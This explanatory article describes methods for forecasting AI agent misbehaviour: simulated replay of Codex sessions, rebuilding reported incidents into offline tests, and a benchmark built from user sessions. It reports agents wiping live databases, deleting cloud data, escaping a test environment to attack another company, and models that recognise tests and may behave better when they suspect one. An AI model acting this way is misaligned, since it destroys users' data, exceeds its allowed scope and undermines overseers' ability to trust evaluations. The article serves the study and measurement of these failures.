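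These figures don't show that every benchmark score is wrong, because a model that can identify a test when asked may still ignore the fact while working, and recognising a SWE-bench test doesn't fix the bug. The problem is more serious for claims about an agent's conduct. If an agent leaves live records alone only when it suspects a test, it will get a perfect score and then damage records at work. Replaying old conversations reduces this risk for chat, because they supply nearly everything the model sees.

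### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's next step also depends on the state of files, databases and websites at that moment. Researchers can rarely restore that state fully, and an unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage they want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the response to each of the agent's tool calls. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

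They gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new agent repeats an old command, the simulator can return the old result, including any connection failure.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands that need no network in a container and return the real output.
- **Past tool calls and responses.** A searchable collection from other sessions shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
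- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

Another model then received the opening of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator and this judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still spot the difference.

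A simulated response can also look real but leave out what matters. In the payroll session, the simulator might report that the command changed eleven records without an error, as the real database did. But nothing in the session would lead it to simulate the payroll program's failure on Friday.

OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with both Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The monitor can make mistakes, but the comparison is more reliable than either count alone because both models ran the same tasks.

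This replay was less convincing than the earlier one. The judge picked Astra's simulated ending over the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Other models produced those original sessions, so Astra may just be more likely to mention that it could be in a test. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

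### Rebuilding reported incidents

Incident replay starts with reports like those in incident databases. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents find such reports, check them against more detailed sources and turn them into offline tests. In November 2026 they reported 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each replication cost $3.28 to build, far less than a FrontierCode task.

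Nearly every replication comes with a control that removes only the hazard that the report blames. For the Replit deletion, the agent has to repair a search function during a freeze on changes. In the incident version, the application's own tests use the live database, so running them wipes 1,206 records. In the control, they use a temporary database. A program then inspects the database and ignores what the agent says it did. The result is a difference between two probabilities:

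effect of the hazard = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. In the Replit replication, they wiped the live records in about half of the runs and in none of the 15 control runs.

Wang and colleagues say that they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of replications. That figure combines quite different outcomes:

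| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five current models did the harm | 57 |
| Only an older or weaker model did it | 23 |
| A model did it after the researchers changed the replication | 16 |
| No model did it | 12 |

One harmful run was enough to count as a replication. The five models' rate of harm was statistically significantly higher than the control's in only 32 of the 108 replications. The 23 incidents that only older or weaker models repeated may be mistakes that newer models no longer make.

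The researchers also had to guess a lot, because reports rarely include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the output that the agent had just read. They filled the gaps with neutral defaults. Of the 12 failures that no model repeated, seven involved destructive actions or cloud systems, including versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The reports of those seven gave the harmful command but little of what had led to it.

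To check how much the guesses mattered, a different AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Harm occurred at similar rates in the two sets, in 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33. But only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same outcome in both versions, recurring in both or in neither, which is about what chance would produce. A replication therefore tests one plausible version of an event, and another builder's version may give a different result.

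Incident replay works very well for testing remedies. Wang and colleagues took the replications that each model failed most often and added a short note after every tool output. When the note didn't mention the hazard, the models still did harm in 83% to 98% of runs. When it stated the hazard and its consequence, the rate fell to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the others. Repeating the user's rule helped much less, leaving harm at 67% to 80%. The payroll company might therefore do better to attach a warning to the database ("changing a username before Friday will stop that person's pay") than to repeat the rule, though it would first have to learn how the payroll program finds people.

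The rates of 18% to 33% are not failure rates at work, because every one of those runs contained the hazard. For that, a company also needs to know how often the hazard comes up:

failures per session = share of sessions with the hazard × share of those that fail

Suppose a new request conflicts with a standing rule in 2% of the payroll company's sessions, and replay shows that its agent mishandles a quarter of such conflicts. The company should then expect one such failure in every 200 sessions. It needs its own records for this estimate, because replay can show how often the agent mishandles a conflict but not how often conflicts occur.

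A test built from one incident can also make a wider problem look solved. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards built a test that offered a similar opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol took it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Yet in the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's serious flags had fallen only by about half. In a simulated security exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI warns that a score of zero on its test doesn't show that Astra stays within every boundary.

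### A benchmark from users' sessions

Benchmark designers can also start from sessions in which nothing notable went wrong. For *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks from sessions on DuMate, an agent platform with millions of users. The tasks include writing reports, editing spreadsheets and coding, and 159 combine at least two broad kinds of work. For each task, the researchers chose one request, restored the files as they were just before it, and kept the earlier conversation. They then scored the agent's output with checklists and an AI judge.

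This preserves a real person's request and the clutter in their folders. But the researchers merged any follow-up messages about the same request into one complete instruction and discarded requests that stayed ambiguous. SWE-INTERACT's results suggest that merging makes the work much easier. In the payroll session, the bug fix and the clean-up might become one instruction, and a reviewer who noticed the conflict with Friday's rule would have good reason to drop the task.

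Niu and colleagues also added difficulties of their own, including missing software, misleading files and network faults. Every 45 seconds, the agent had a 35% chance of being unable to look up web addresses for six seconds. Such faults help to compare agents. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the heaviest clutter lowered one agent's score by 20 points out of 100 and another's by fewer than two. But the designers chose how often the faults occur, so the scores don't show how agents would cope with the faults that DuMate's users meet. The tasks also came from DuMate's users, and DuMate's own agent came first with all four models in the study.

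### What the tests lose

| | Deployment simulation | Incident replay | DuMateBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Kept word for word | Reconstructed from a report | Kept, with follow-ups merged |
| Files and systems | Partly restored, partly simulated | Rebuilt, with gaps filled by guesses | Files restored, faults added |
| The user's reaction | Lost | Lost or scripted | Lost |
| Slow change over weeks | Lost | Lost | Lost |
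| New uses | Lost until new records include them | Lost until someone reports a failure | Lost until designers add new sessions |
| Very rare failures | Mostly missed | Kept if reported, but without a rate | Mostly missed |

**The user's reaction** matters most when a person is supposed to prevent the harm. In 135 of the ROGUE-AI runs, a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, and none of these runs did any harm. But this user, unlike the payroll developer, checked every action and approved only what the task had asked for. The replications show that confirmation works when the user pays attention, but they don't measure how often real users do.

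Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. But their graders judged single chat replies, so this is weak evidence about agents whose users approve, correct or ignore them over several hours.

Even the rates that replay measures well drift over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the weeks one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. Replaying more recent conversations should improve the forecasts, but it wouldn't show whether a supervisor reads less carefully in her sixth month than in her first.

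**New uses** are a problem because people give a better agent different work. Old records contain the jobs users trusted the old agent with, phrased to suit it. Williams and colleagues tested how much outdated records matter by replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for ordinary chat. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. Researchers outside the AI companies would probably do better with SWE-chat's coding sessions than with WildChat.

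**Very rare failures** seldom turn up in a random sample of any practical size. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If 1% of sessions involve live data and nearly all destructive failures happen in those sessions, a company could replay only that 1% and divide the failure rate by 100 to estimate the rate across all sessions. The company would first have to know which sessions are risky. A filter for work on live systems could easily have skipped a session like the one at PocketOS, because it began in the practice copy.
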